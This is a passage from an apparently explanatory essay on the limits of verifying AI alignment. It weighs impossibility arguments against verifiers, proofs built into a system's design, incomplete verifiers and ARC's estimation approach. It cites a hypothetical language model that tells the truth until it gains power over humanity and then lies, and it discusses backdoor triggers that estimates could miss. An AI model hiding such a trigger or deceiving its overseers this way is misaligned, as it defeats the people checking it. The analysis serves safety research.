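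Agarwal also gives a statistical argument, which is meant to hold even if P = NP. It uses a classifier that outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output on every input outside the narrow range between 0.04 and 0.06. If a verifier has tested no input in that range, its results are the same for both, so to be sound it must reject both, including the aligned one. However many tests it runs, some pair of classifiers will cause this problem.

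The statistical argument is correct for a verifier that sees only outputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and someone who knows θ can compare it with 0.05. A verifier can also use the weights of a ReLU network if they are known. Verifying such a network is a co-NP problem, so it would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P = NP. The argument therefore applies to networks with secret weights, not to finite networks in general.

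A similar gap affects a claim by the philosopher Marcus Arvan in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that moment would fit both rules, so Arvan concludes that no research could have determined in advance which one it had learned. (The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.)

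Arvan is right that finite testing can't establish how a model will behave in untested situations. He extends this conclusion to mechanistic interpretability, arguing that researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of the situations a model might face. But a proof based on the code or the weights covers every input at once. A program that lies after a certain date must differ somewhere from one that never lies, and the difference may be visible long before that date. Nobody can yet find such differences reliably in large language models, and the hardness results give reason to doubt that any fast method will always find them. This is a serious practical problem, but Arvan's argument doesn't show that it can't be solved.

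### Proofs about one system

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out designing a particular system together with a proof that it is safe, and Melo and colleagues recommend this approach. They propose starting with a few components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

For instance, x/2 and 1 − x both turn numbers between 0 and 1 into numbers between 0 and 1, so we know without testing that a chain of these steps, of any length, does the same. But some properties can be lost when we join components. The output of x + 1 is never more than 1 above the input, yet doing this step twice gives x + 2. The method therefore requires a property that carries over from the parts to the whole, and no one has written down such a property for "acts in accordance with human values".

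Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter. The judge examines the network's output, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless stock answer. As long as the network and the judge both finish, the system satisfies the judge whatever the network does. Developers still have to define the judge, which Melo and colleagues say is the main practical problem. For an agent that runs a model in a loop, they add a limit on the number of steps, since otherwise the agent may never produce a final output to judge.

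Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness makes systems decidable only one at a time. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures. A table that records a program's run from start to finish is one such structure, and deciding whether any correct table exists would solve the halting problem.

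An engineer who wants to deploy one network of known size doesn't need a guarantee about all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed finite system is decidable, though often impractical to decide. The reply is more relevant to systems that rewrite themselves, since a proof about the current version may not cover the next one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Here too, designers could restrict the system by letting it install a new version only with a proof that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule. The system would then have to give up safe improvements for which it couldn't find such a proof.

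### Verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown"

A verifier can be sound and fast if it doesn't have to be complete. One such method is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, layer by layer. The network

y = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

always outputs 0.6. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each ReLU term. The method treats the two terms as if they could vary separately, so it can conclude only that y lies between −0.4 and 1.6. Asked whether y is always at least 0.5, it answers "unknown". If we divide the range of x into ten equal parts and run the method on each part, the terms can differ by at most 0.1, and it proves that y is at least 0.5 everywhere.

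Agarwal tried the method on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method proved that it did so for a square covering 49 per cent of that region. For squares covering 64 per cent or more, the result was inconclusive, and for the whole region the method could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

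Agarwal presents this as confirmation that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, but the network is small enough to check exactly. Each of the 32 hidden units switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output is at a corner of one of them, and a computer can check every corner in well under a second. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere. If it did, no sound verifier should have approved the whole region. The experiment shows how one fast method loses precision. The limits that follow from NP-hardness appear only with much larger networks, where the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

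### Estimates instead of yes-or-no answers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network behaves badly, without deciding whether it ever does. Estimating can be much easier than deciding. Deciding whether some assignment makes a 3-SAT formula true is NP-complete, but 10,000 random assignments are enough to estimate the share of assignments that do, usually to within one percentage point. Random sampling works equally well for estimating a network's average output, even if the network is hard to verify.

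Sampling is of little use for very rare events, and ARC hopes to do better by using the network's structure. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a second program classifies an output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this directly, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

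In general, ARC expects the explanation of a network's structure to be far too complicated for people to understand. It could be as long as the list of weights. An algorithm would read it and would have to deduce the estimate from the structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose the algorithm has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 on each. A sampling method would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ until it has an explanation of why other inputs also give 1.

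ARC's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation of this kind, at most a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. ARC also hopes that finding the explanation will take at most about as much computation as training the network. No one has proved either claim. So far, ARC has reported methods that compete with sampling on some random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

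Neither the halting problem nor NP-hardness rules this programme out, because an estimate doesn't have to determine whether a bad input exists. For the same reason, even a very accurate estimate can miss a backdoor. If one input in 2¹⁰⁰ triggers a catastrophe, the average over all inputs is almost the same as it would be without the trigger. ARC plans to search for kinds of input on which catastrophes are as likely as possible, and then train the network to behave well on them. The search would still miss an attacker's secret password unless the explanation of the network's structure revealed it.
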